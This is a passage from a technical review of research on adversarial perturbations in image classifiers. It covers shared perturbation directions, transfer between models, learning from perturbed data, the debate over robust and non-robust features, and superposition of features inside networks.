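The constant increases as more of the gradient lies in V. The leading singular directions of the gradients are a good choice of V because no space of the same dimension contains more of the gradients. Suppose that these directions contain 90 per cent of the gradients' total squared length, after scaling each gradient to length 1. Dohmatob and colleagues' formula then guarantees that at least 87 per cent of the gradients have at least half their length in V. A random 100-dimensional subspace of the image space would typically contain only about 2.6 per cent of a gradient's length.

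In this theory the attacker may choose a different vector in V for each image, so only a one-dimensional V gives a universal perturbation. On MNIST digits 0 and 8, the first singular direction of the gradients was far stronger than the others, and the fooling rate along that direction rose rapidly with the size of the perturbation. The theory therefore explains well why a single direction works better than random noise for these two digits, but it does not cover the many boundaries that a thousand-class network has for each image.

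Finding some adversarial perturbations in a small subspace is weak evidence of shared structure. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 and succeeded more than 98.6 per cent of the time. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) relates an attack's success within a subspace to the subspace's dimension as a fraction of the input's dimension. A claim that a subspace is special therefore needs a comparison with other subspaces of the same dimension and perturbations of the same size, such as the one between 10 and 38 per cent for CaffeNet.

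### Shared directions in adversarially trained networks

In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) applied the decomposition to a digit classifier before and after adversarial training, using FGSM perturbations of MNIST test images as the columns. For the standard network, the singular values fell quickly, and a random vector from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled it on 36 per cent of other test images. For the adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and a vector chosen the same way fooled it on 1.7 per cent.

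They conclude that the perturbations of adversarially trained networks have no shared direction. The singular values fall more slowly, which supports the weaker claim that these perturbations have less in common. The 1.7 per cent is harder to interpret, because adversarial training is meant to make a network resist perturbations of this size, including those designed for a single image. A fairer test would be to enlarge the perturbations until image-specific attacks worked equally well on both networks, then compare the shared directions.

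The experiments with people suggested that attacks on an adversarially trained network have to alter larger features. If so, we would expect the network's perturbations to have less in common across images, because larger features have to fit the particular image. However, the evidence on shared directions comes from images of digits, while the experiments with people used photographs of animals.

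Gupta and colleagues' main method computes perturbations from a linear approximation of a trained network. They removed the network's non-linear activation functions and replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, with averaging. This left a linear model with a weight vector uⱼ for each class j. They subtracted uⱼ from the average of the other classes' weight vectors, took the sign of each component, and applied the result to every image of class j. The method requires no images. On ImageNet networks, the perturbations fooled their source model 34 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for random perturbations. The computed perturbations also pointed in much the same direction as the leading singular vectors in the MNIST experiment.

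Gupta and colleagues also fitted flat surfaces to points on the boundaries between pairs of digits, and 38 of 81 boundaries fitted well (a predicted R² of at least 0.9). Both this result and the success of the linear model may be compatible with the curvature account, because a boundary can be flat in nearly every direction and strongly curved in a few, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported. The class-wise perturbations also have an easier task, since each only has to work on one class, whose images mostly lie on the same side of the relevant boundaries. For the adversarially trained network, none of the 81 boundaries fitted well, although Sotoudeh and Thakur found robust networks to be more linear around their test images. Such a network may be close to linear near each image but have boundaries that face different ways near different images.

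### Low rank within an image and inside a network

Some later results about "low-rank" perturbations concern a different kind of structure, which lies within a single perturbation. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) treated each colour channel of a perturbation as a matrix, with the image's rows and columns, and computed its singular value decomposition. Keeping only the top fifth of the singular values barely weakened the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 images. The reduced attacks had a median L2 size of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals.

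A picture has low rank in this sense when its rows resemble one another, as in broad stripes or smooth shading. Two low-rank perturbations can still have no directions in common. Liu and colleagues also give a proof based on the fact that each gradient step is a combination of at most C vectors, one for each class. This is true of any classifier, but the C vectors can differ from image to image and change during the attack. The proof therefore does not show that many images share a common space, or that a perturbation's rows resemble one another.

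Their attack experiments are more relevant. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the gradients of a reference model, then restricted attacks on other models to the patterns this network could produce. With one attack that uses only the predicted label, the median perturbation needed to fool a vision transformer shrank from 1.63 to about 1.1. The method still helped when the reference model had a different architecture and the images came from a different subject, such as faces for an attack on a bird classifier. Some general structure evidently carries over, though it may be little more than smoothness, which would help an attacker avoid wasting guesses on fine noise.

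For adversarial patches, which are visible patterns placed on part of an image, the decomposition does compare many perturbations. In *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) took 375 patches that hide people from an object detector and rebuilt each from 64 common components. The detector's precision was 0.84 with plain grey patches, 0.57 with the original patches and 0.70 with the rebuilt ones, so the common components kept about half of the effect. Non-linear ways of compressing the patches did no better.

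However, patches made with the same optimisation settings tended to affect the detector's internal activity similarly, so some of what they share comes from the attack procedure. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that a statistical signature of early attacks came from the algorithms used and wasn't necessary for an attack to succeed.

In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) decomposed the changes that perturbations cause inside a network into components. They ran targeted attacks between eight classes on five ImageNet networks and subtracted each clean image's activity in a late layer from that of its attacked version. Depending on the network and attack, between 0.3 and 11.5 per cent of the possible components accounted for half of the variance in these changes, and between 7.6 and 58.3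 per cent accounted for 90 per cent of it, so the subset is not always small. To attribute this concentration to the attacks, we would also need the same figures for ordinary differences between clean images, because a network's activity may already be concentrated in a few directions.

To test the components' effect, Mikriukov and colleagues also extracted three from the changes for each attack and moved the clean images' activity along one at a time. In the cases they show, at least one component was enough to raise the target class's probability and lower the original's, although more slowly than the full change did. When the target was "taxi", attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit contained many similar components, as did attacks made with different algorithms, so the shared directions depended mainly on the target.

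Some of the resemblance between components comes from the extraction method, which sets all negative changes to zero and uses a decomposition whose components have no negative entries. Two such vectors can never have a negative cosine, and if their entries were the magnitudes of unrelated noise, the cosine would be about 0.64. The separate clusters that the components form are more telling, since similarity is higher inside a cluster than outside it. But perturbations aimed at the same target also resemble one another in a linear classifier.

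### Counting the directions that two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many different ways of fooling one model also fool another. For a given image, they constructed as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible, each expected to raise the source model's loss enough to cause an error, and then tried them all on a second model.

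The number of mutually perpendicular directions that can each fool a model depends on how much stronger the attack is than it needs to be. The squared cosines between the gradient and these directions add up to at most 1, so if each direction needs a cosine of at least α to succeed, at most 1/α² of them can. For example, if a perturbation along the gradient would still work at 1/6.7 of the permitted size, each direction needs a cosine of only about 0.15, and up to 44 directions can succeed.

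On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions for a small fully connected network (the source model), and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper one (the test model). Random perturbations of the same size within the span of these directions fooled the source model 99 per cent of the time and the test model 89 per cent. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source model and only 2.24 fooled the test model.

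These counts show that successful perturbations fill a broad region, and that convolutional networks shared less of this region than fully connected ones. They don't measure how many separate weaknesses two models share. Two identical linear classifiers with two classes have only one relevant direction, w, and their perturbations form a matrix of rank one. Yet this method could find 44 perpendicular perturbations that fool both, each with a small component along w and a large irrelevant one. Doubling the size limit would quadruple the number.

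Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were by moving from each image in a fixed direction and noting where each model's classification changed. For most pairs among a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. This was true not only along adversarial directions but also along lines towards images of other classes and along random directions.

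Adversarial training moved the boundary surprisingly little. Along adversarial directions, an undefended network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average. Its distance from another network's boundary was 0.32 when the other network was also undefended and 0.63 when the other network had been adversarially trained. A perturbation of about 2.3, well within the limit of 5, would therefore typically cross both boundaries. Since the boundaries moved so little, the training may have mostly hidden the gradients that an attacker needs. The experiment used an early form of adversarial training on digits, and the result may not hold for the stronger PGD version.

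### When transfer fails

Models can be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial perturbations without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. But they also proved that, for some simple models and data, shifting an image along the difference between the two classes' averages fools any accurate linear model and can fool more complex ones. Whether models share a weakness therefore depends on both the data and the kinds of function the models can learn.

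*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) isolates one reason transfer can fail. The paper compares two networks that compute the same function but represent images differently. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image x. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q, so Q cancels in the output. Any change to the image has the same effect on both outputs, but a change δ to the internal representation alters the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ.

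If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best change for the first network is as likely to help as to harm the second, and its average effect there is zero. Its typical strength is 1/√H of the original, or about 4 per cent when H is 512. Two networks can therefore share every weakness to changed images even when the directions in their hidden layers appear unrelated. This problem does not arise for Mikriukov and colleagues, who compared directions only within one network.

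Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Universal perturbations of the input worked almost as well on other networks as on the source models, while perturbations added to a hidden layer mostly did not transfer. Those added to the first layer sometimes did, possibly because the networks' representations had not yet diverged much there. Optimising against more networks at once did not improve transfer, whereas Menn and colleagues got gains from averaging over many models. Gupta's networks all had the same architecture, so they may have had few individual peculiarities for averaging to remove.

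Transfer between different architectures is a harder test of whether models share directions. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares five ResNet-18 networks with four vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Perturbations designed for one ResNet transferred much better to the other ResNets than to the transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports similar results for networks that compare satellite images. The highest transfer rate between two different networks was 26.6 per cent, for a pair with the same type of encoder (the part that turns an image into features).

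The rate for the same two networks in the opposite direction was 12.8 per cent. The ImageNet table above has similar asymmetries, such as 63 per cent from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 and 47 per cent in reverse. The cosine between two perturbations doesn't depend on their order, so a transfer rate can't measure only how much two models' perturbations have in common. It also depends on how easily the test model is fooled and how much of the source model's perturbation affects only that model.

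Universal perturbations can also fail to transfer between models. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of driving systems, optimises one perturbation per system over many driving scenes and adds it to every frame from a camera. Transfer was partly successful within one family of systems but close to zero between systems with different architectures. The systems also crop, join and resize the camera images differently, which could spoil a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions even if the underlying networks had similar weaknesses.

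A small filter avoids this dependence on position, because it computes each pixel's change from the pixels around it. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that optimises such filters, some only three pixels wide, and finds that they transfer across three image models. The same filter produces a different perturbation for each photograph. It is a simple example of the kind of function that Menn thought might turn a photograph directly into its averaged perturbation. Stacking the perturbations in a matrix could easily fail to reveal the filter that produced them, because they need not have any direction in common.

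## Training a classifier on perturbations alone

Perturbations can look like noise and point in different directions for different images, yet still carry information about their target classes. Perturbation learning tests this by training a new classifier on data in which only the perturbations help to predict the labels. If the classifier then does well on ordinary, unperturbed photographs, the perturbations must have contained information that is also useful for classifying ordinary images.

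### The procedure and its results

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) started with a standard classifier and its training images. For each image, they picked a target class, ran a targeted attack with a small budget (an L2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10), and relabelled the image as the target class. To a person, the dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this dataset in the usual way and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

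They chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so a network that ignored the perturbations would score about 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, every class has its own target, so all dogs might be labelled "horse". The visible object then predicts the label perfectly during training, but a network that learned this association would call every clean dog a horse and score close to zero.

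| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target results are more impressive than they look, because the network had to rely on a faint pattern rather than an obvious object that predicted the training labels just as well.

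Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with more datasets and attacks. The often-quoted accuracies of 77 per cent on CIFAR-10, 92 per cent on MNIST and 54 per cent on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) are their results for L2 attacks with random targets.

| Perturbations in the training data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
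|---|---|---|---|
| L2, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| L2, fixed targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| L-infinity, random targets | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| L-infinity, fixed targets | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| A few pixels, random targets | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| A few pixels, fixed targets | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |
| L2, added to random noise instead of photographs | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |

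The effect is real, but its strength varies. When the attack changed only a few pixels of each digit and the targets were fixed, the new network relied on the visible digit and was almost always wrong. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, changing a few pixels per image was enough for 54.9 per cent accuracy. The last row is for networks trained without any real pictures. They did well above chance on digits and clothes but not on CIFAR-10, possibly because noise is too unlike photographs for learning to transfer from one to the other.

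### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues explain these results with a definition. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on clean images:

E[y·f(x)] = ρ, with ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if some of this correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

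E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

A linear feature, f(x) = w·x plus a constant, is easier to attack when images vary little along the direction of w, because a small step is then large relative to that variation. Under an L2 budget of ε, the attacker can lower y·f(x) by ε|w|. If σ is the standard deviation of the images along the direction of w, scaling f to variance 1 makes |w| equal to 1/σ, so the attack lowers the feature's correlation with the label from ρ to ρ − ε/σ. Two features with ρ = 0.2 predict the class equally well on clean images, but an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the correlation to 0.1 if σ = 5 and to −0.3 if σ = 1.

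Ordinary training rewards a network only for ρ, so the network will use both robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the non-robust ones. This account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn the same predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five architectures on a fixed-target dataset computed from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the dataset were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

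The definition of a useful non-robust feature covers cases that the experiment rules out. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a function that has the same values on all the data but changes abruptly near the data points. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding a useless fragile function to a useful robust one also gives a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. But an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part. A network trained with fixed targets would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on clean images. Since the networks did not fail, the perturbations must have contained something predictive in its own right.

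### Why a network can learn from wrong labels

In their theoretical work, Kumano and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer, two classes and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After very long training, such a network gives the same answers as a linear classifier whose weights are a sum of the training images:

w = Σₙ λₙyₙxₙ,

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ its label (+1 or −1) and λₙ a positive weight. An attack on this classifier's decision boundary moves an image by ε along w or against it, depending on the target. Every perturbation is therefore a faint weighted sum of all the training images, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.

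To see how this can outweigh wrong labels, take N = 1,000 perpendicular images with equal weights. Let each have length 30, which is roughly the length of a CIFAR-10 image. Their signed sum has length 30 × √1,000 ≈ 949. Let u be the direction of that sum, which separates the two classes. An attack with ε = 0.5 adds 0.5u to an image if its target t is +1 and subtracts 0.5u if its target is −1. Training on the perturbed images with random targets gives new weights:

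w′ = Σₙ tₙ(xₙ + 0.5tₙu) = Σₙ tₙxₙ + 500u.

Since tₙ² = 1, all 1,000 perturbations push the weights in the same direction, and their contributions add up to Nε = 500 along u. The photographs with their wrong labels contribute Σₙ tₙxₙ, which has a length of about 949. But because the signs tₙ are random, this contribution is spread over the many directions of the training images, and its component along u is typically only about ±30.

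For a new image, also of length 30, with a component of 5 along u, the perturbations add 2,500 to the score, and the wrong labels typically add or subtract up to about 900. The new classifier will therefore nearly always classify such an image correctly. The weak common component adds up over many images, as it does in an average over many models.

The clean training images are an exception. Each has a component of only about 0.95 along u, which contributes 474 towards the correct answer, but its wrong label contributes 900 towards the wrong one. Kumano and colleagues' theorem has the same exception. As the number of images and pixels grows, the new classifier agrees with the original on almost every input, but it may disagree on inputs that closely resemble a few training images.

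The example illustrates the mechanism but violates the theorem's conditions. For 1,000 images of length 30, the theorem requires dot products below 0.3, or cosines below about 0.0003. In our example the perturbations alone raise some of the dot products to about 1.2. Even random noise patterns of CIFAR-10's size typically have cosines of about 0.018, and real photographs are further still from perpendicular, because pixel values are never negative. The theorem also assumes:

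- a hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and shrink negative ones
- output weights that do not change during training
- infinitely long training in infinitely small steps, with an exponential or logistic loss
- a perturbation budget that shrinks as the number of images grows.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, which Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki also published in 2024, removes most of these restrictions. It allows any data, any training time and any perturbation size, and it uses an ordinary one-step gradient attack on the network itself. In exchange, it requires a very wide hidden layer. Each weight in such a layer moves so little during training that almost every unit stays active for the same inputs, which makes the network's learning nearly linear. For the simplest loss, the perturbation of image xₙ then points along

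Σₖ yₖΦ(xₙ, xₖ)xₖ + a small remainder,

with a sign that depends on the target. Φ is a positive weight that is larger when xₖ is similar to xₙ, so different images now receive different perturbations.

Kumano and colleagues prove that a second network trained on such perturbations, with or without the photographs underneath, gives the same answer as the original on any input that meets certain conditions. Two simplified scores, one for each network, must have the same sign and both be far enough from zero. More pixels always make these conditions easier to meet, while more images, larger perturbations and longer training help only up to a point.

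The required width grows at least with the square of the number of input values, which is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, before counting constants and training time. In practice, about 100 hidden units were enough for synthetic data with 100 input values. Depth is the more serious limitation. In both theorems a perturbation is a sum of raw training images, but a deep network can respond to parts and textures that no sum of whole images would show.

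### Leakage of robust features

Neither theorem distinguishes robust from non-robust features. In the worked example, the new classifier learned a robust feature, the component along u, from the perturbations. Every training image lies 0.95 from the boundary, so a perturbation of 0.5 does not change the original classifier's answer on any of them. This makes the component robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

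With fixed targets, where every image receives the opposite label, the photographs contribute −949 along u. The perturbations still contribute +500, so the new classifier learns the classes the wrong way round. It learns them correctly only if ε exceeds 0.95, which is also the size at which the perturbations begin to reverse the original classifier's answers. In this model, then, fixed targets succeed only if the feature is non-robust, while random targets can succeed whether or not it is robust. Kumano and colleagues' main results on agreement assume random targets. For reversed labels, they need the additional assumption that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features.

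In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) looked for such leakage in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 data. Goh trained a new linear classifier using only ten linear features from an adversarially trained linear model. After training on the random-target data, it classified 23.5 per cent of clean test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. After training on the fixed-target data, it classified only 6.8 per cent correctly. (Goh compares the 23.5 per cent with a total of 88, but that is the ImageNet total. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3.) The leakage could be larger, because ten linear features are only a small part of what a deep network might extract.

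In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the objection to random targets and say it was one reason they included fixed ones. That is a good answer for the fixed-target result, which Goh also considers plausible evidence of non-robust features. But accepting the objection means that the best-known accuracies, including 77 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 92 per cent on MNIST, are the least informative about non-robust features, and that the figures to compare are 43 and 38 per cent.

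Even with fixed targets, the network may rely more on the visible object than on the perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues report that their networks relied more on the perturbations. In Nakkiran's replication with an L-infinity attack, the network relied more on the visible object. It gave clean CIFAR-10 images their correct label 23.7 per cent of the time and the label assigned to images of their class in training 40.4 per cent of the time. With an L2 attack, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 per cent. How much a network learns from perturbations evidently depends on the type and strength of the attack.

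### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main result is that some perturbations fool a network without containing anything another network can learn. To construct them, he trained eleven ResNet-18s from different starting weights and attacked one, pushing it towards the target class while keeping the other ten on the correct class. Exploiting a weakness that the networks share would move all of them, so the attack has to rely on weaknesses peculiar to the attacked network.

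With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a freshly trained one only 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. A network trained on these perturbations with fixed targets reached 2.5 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 23.7 per cent for one trained on PGD perturbations.

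The perturbations might have contained a weak signal that the visible objects outweighed, so a score of 2.5 per cent does not by itself prove that they contained none. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with random targets, so that the visible objects gave no information about the labels. The new network scored 11.3 per cent, close to guessing, compared with 62.0 per cent when trained on ordinary perturbations. With fixed targets, the scores were 7.8 and 33.4 per cent.

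Nakkiran also built a dataset in which vulnerability has nothing to do with non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data. After it had been trained until it reproduced nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Overfitting to wrong labels is one possible source of such weaknesses, and overlap between stored features, as in superposition, could be another.

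Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that standard attacks exploit useful features, not that all adversarial perturbations come from such features. On their account, a network would still be vulnerable if every "bug" were removed. They add that the perturbations from which a classifier learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer, which fits the relationship they had found across five architectures. The two sides disagree little about the facts, but the exchange rules out a single cause for all perturbations. It is still unclear how common each kind is.

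Crawford and colleagues estimated the proportions in 2026. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their starting weights, and measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of those four. They divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value of 1 means the other networks respond to the perturbed image as they would to a normal image of a different class, and a value near 0 means the perturbation barely changes their output. The table covers only attacks that succeeded against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

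| L-infinity budget | Successful perturbations with a value below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that the smallest successful perturbations mostly exploit peculiarities of one network and that larger ones mostly exploit features of the data. Their figures probably overstate the contrast. A small perturbation that exploits a shared feature might push one network over its decision boundary but barely change the outputs of four others that are very confident in the correct answer. It would then be counted as exploiting a peculiarity of the first network. As with low transfer rates, a weak perturbation is hard to distinguish from one that exploits such a peculiarity.

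Two other results support the distinction. Ordinary perturbations still worked 95.1 per cent of the time after random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, but the deliberately non-transferable ones worked only 3.9 per cent of the time. Crawford and colleagues also trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss. At a budget of 1/255, the share of perturbations with values below 0.1 fell from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent, yet the average L2 size needed to manipulate features of the data remained 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network. If there were only one kind of weakness, a training method that reduced the share so much would probably have changed the L2 size too.

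### Learning from a model's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questions whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, had it label the training images, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed images with their wrong labels scored 49.7 per cent on the correctly labelled test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91 per cent of real digits.

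Wallace interprets both results, and those of Ilyas and colleagues, as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. The labels come from a trained model, and with enough labels a new network can partly reconstruct how that model classifies. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis, since imitation can improve a network's accuracy only if the features it learns are useful. They add that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images also matched the attacked network's outputs, but a new network trained on those images learned nothing about the original task.

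The reply explains why the features must be useful but not why they must be non-robust. A dress that a network takes for an 8 may well have a curve or a narrow waist that a person could also point out. Wallace's experiments therefore weaken the inference that a network that can learn from labels that look wrong has learned something people cannot see. The fixed-target result avoids this objection only to the extent that small-budget attacks cannot add recognisable features.

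### Whether other training methods can use the features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a supervised classifier but doubt that these features reveal much about the images. They compare the features to a backdoor, an arbitrary pattern that someone plants in the training data to trigger a chosen label. They argue that a real feature should also be useful to networks that learn without labels.

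Li and colleagues used datasets made with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. It changes a starting image until it produces the same response in a network's last hidden layer as a training image does, rather than attacking towards a label. The new image then receives the training image's label. The resulting dataset is called "non-robust" if the network is a standard one and "robust" if it was adversarially trained. Li and colleagues trained networks on each dataset in three ways that need no labels: matching different crops of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached with natural images.

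For CIFAR-10, the robust dataset gave a ratio of at least 0.79 with every method. The non-robust dataset did well with supervised training, but its ratio fell to 0.43 for matching crops and 0.31 for the worst method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. They also found that perturbations computed for networks trained one way hardly transferred to networks trained another way.

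The comparison with a backdoor goes too far, because nobody planted the non-robust features. They help to classify clean test photographs, so they occur in natural images and correlate with the class. The low ratios may also have a simpler cause. A network trained to fill in hidden patches learns to encode whatever takes up most of the picture, and a faint pattern helps very little with that task, however well it predicts the label. Li and colleagues have shown that networks do not pick up these features without labels. This counts against the idea that every network trained on the same images will share them, but it does not show that the features are unreal.

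### Entangled or recognisable features

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. On its own, the texture may mean nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can imitate it, but it appears in photographs because it is part of a real dog. Springer and colleagues call these features entangled with robust ones. The alternative explanation is that non-robust features are accidents of the dataset, unconnected with the visible object.

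To test this, they trained classifiers on perturbed images with random or fixed targets, as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then tested the classifiers on "robustified" images, made with an adversarially trained network so that only robust features should predict the class. If the classifiers had learned only accidental patterns in the dataset, they should do no better than chance on these images. Those trained with fixed targets should do worse than chance, because their training had paired visible features with the wrong class.

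| Training targets and dataset | Clean test images | Robustified test images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 21–23% | 10% |
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 11–14% | 10% |
| Random, nine-class ImageNet | 49.2% | 24–31% | 11% |
| Fixed, nine-class ImageNet | 38.3% | 22–24% | 11% |

(The ranges cover four adversarially trained networks with L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1.)

Leakage of robust features could explain the results for random targets, but not those for fixed ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with fixed targets is only one to four percentage points above chance, but leakage alone would push it below chance. The ImageNet result is clearer.

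Both depend on the robustified images lacking non-robust features, and Crawford and colleagues give reason to doubt that they do. They trained an ordinary network on robustified CIFAR-10 images. Under attack with a budget of 3/255, its accuracy was 42.2 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for a standard network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255 also affected networks trained from other starting weights. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had built non-robust features from images meant to contain only robust ones. Entanglement between the two kinds of feature would explain this, but so would a failure of the procedure to separate them.

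It also complicates Ilyas and colleagues' view that vulnerability comes from the data. The same images can yield robust or non-robust features depending on how a network processes them, so the training method also matters.

Menn and colleagues go further than Springer and colleagues. In their view, the new classifier learns from generation, meaning the faint but recognisable features of the target class that a perturbation adds. The linear theory is compatible with this, because a sum of training images with opposite signs for the two classes could look like a blurred picture of each. But in photographs they found generation only between similar classes, and perturbation learning also works with targets unrelated to the original class. The 54.9 per cent accuracy from attacks on a few pixels is also hard for them to explain, unless thousands of perturbations add up to a recognisable pattern.

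One could separate these readings by splitting each perturbation before training on it. For each training image and a fixed target class, one would attack many networks and average the resulting perturbations, then take a single network's perturbation and remove its component along that average. The averages and the remainders would form separate training sets, scaled to the same L2 size. People would then try to name the target class from each. They should see each part summed over thousands of images with the same target, because a classifier can also combine that many.

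If the new classifiers learned only from parts in which people could name the target, that would support Menn and colleagues' account. A classifier might instead learn from a part in which people saw nothing. If it also beat chance on robustified images, the content of that part would be entangled with recognisable features, as Springer and colleagues propose. If it did well on clean photographs but no better than chance on robustified ones, it would have learned patterns peculiar to the dataset.

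## Tracing perturbations to overlapping features inside the network

Perturbation learning shows that perturbations can carry information about classes, but it doesn't explain why such a small change to an image changes a network's scores so much. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one also affects others.

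### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as "striped" or "has a beak", as a direction in the space of its activations. If feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and is active with strength aᵢ, the activity of the layer is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

The network can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

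vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference, the activations of the other features weighted by how much their directions overlap with vⱼ. The interference would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, though vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than dimensions along such overlapping directions is called superposition.

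Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to do this when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Few terms in the sum are then nonzero on an ordinary input. The network can also remove small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can get around both protections by changing many features slightly, choosing the signs so that all the interference adds up at one target.

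Suppose an input gives 101 features as separate numbers, and the hidden layer stores one of them, the target, so that it overlaps by 0.1 with each of the other 100. An attacker leaves the target unchanged and raises each of the others by 0.05.

- The length of the push is √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5.
- The change in the target's reading is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5.

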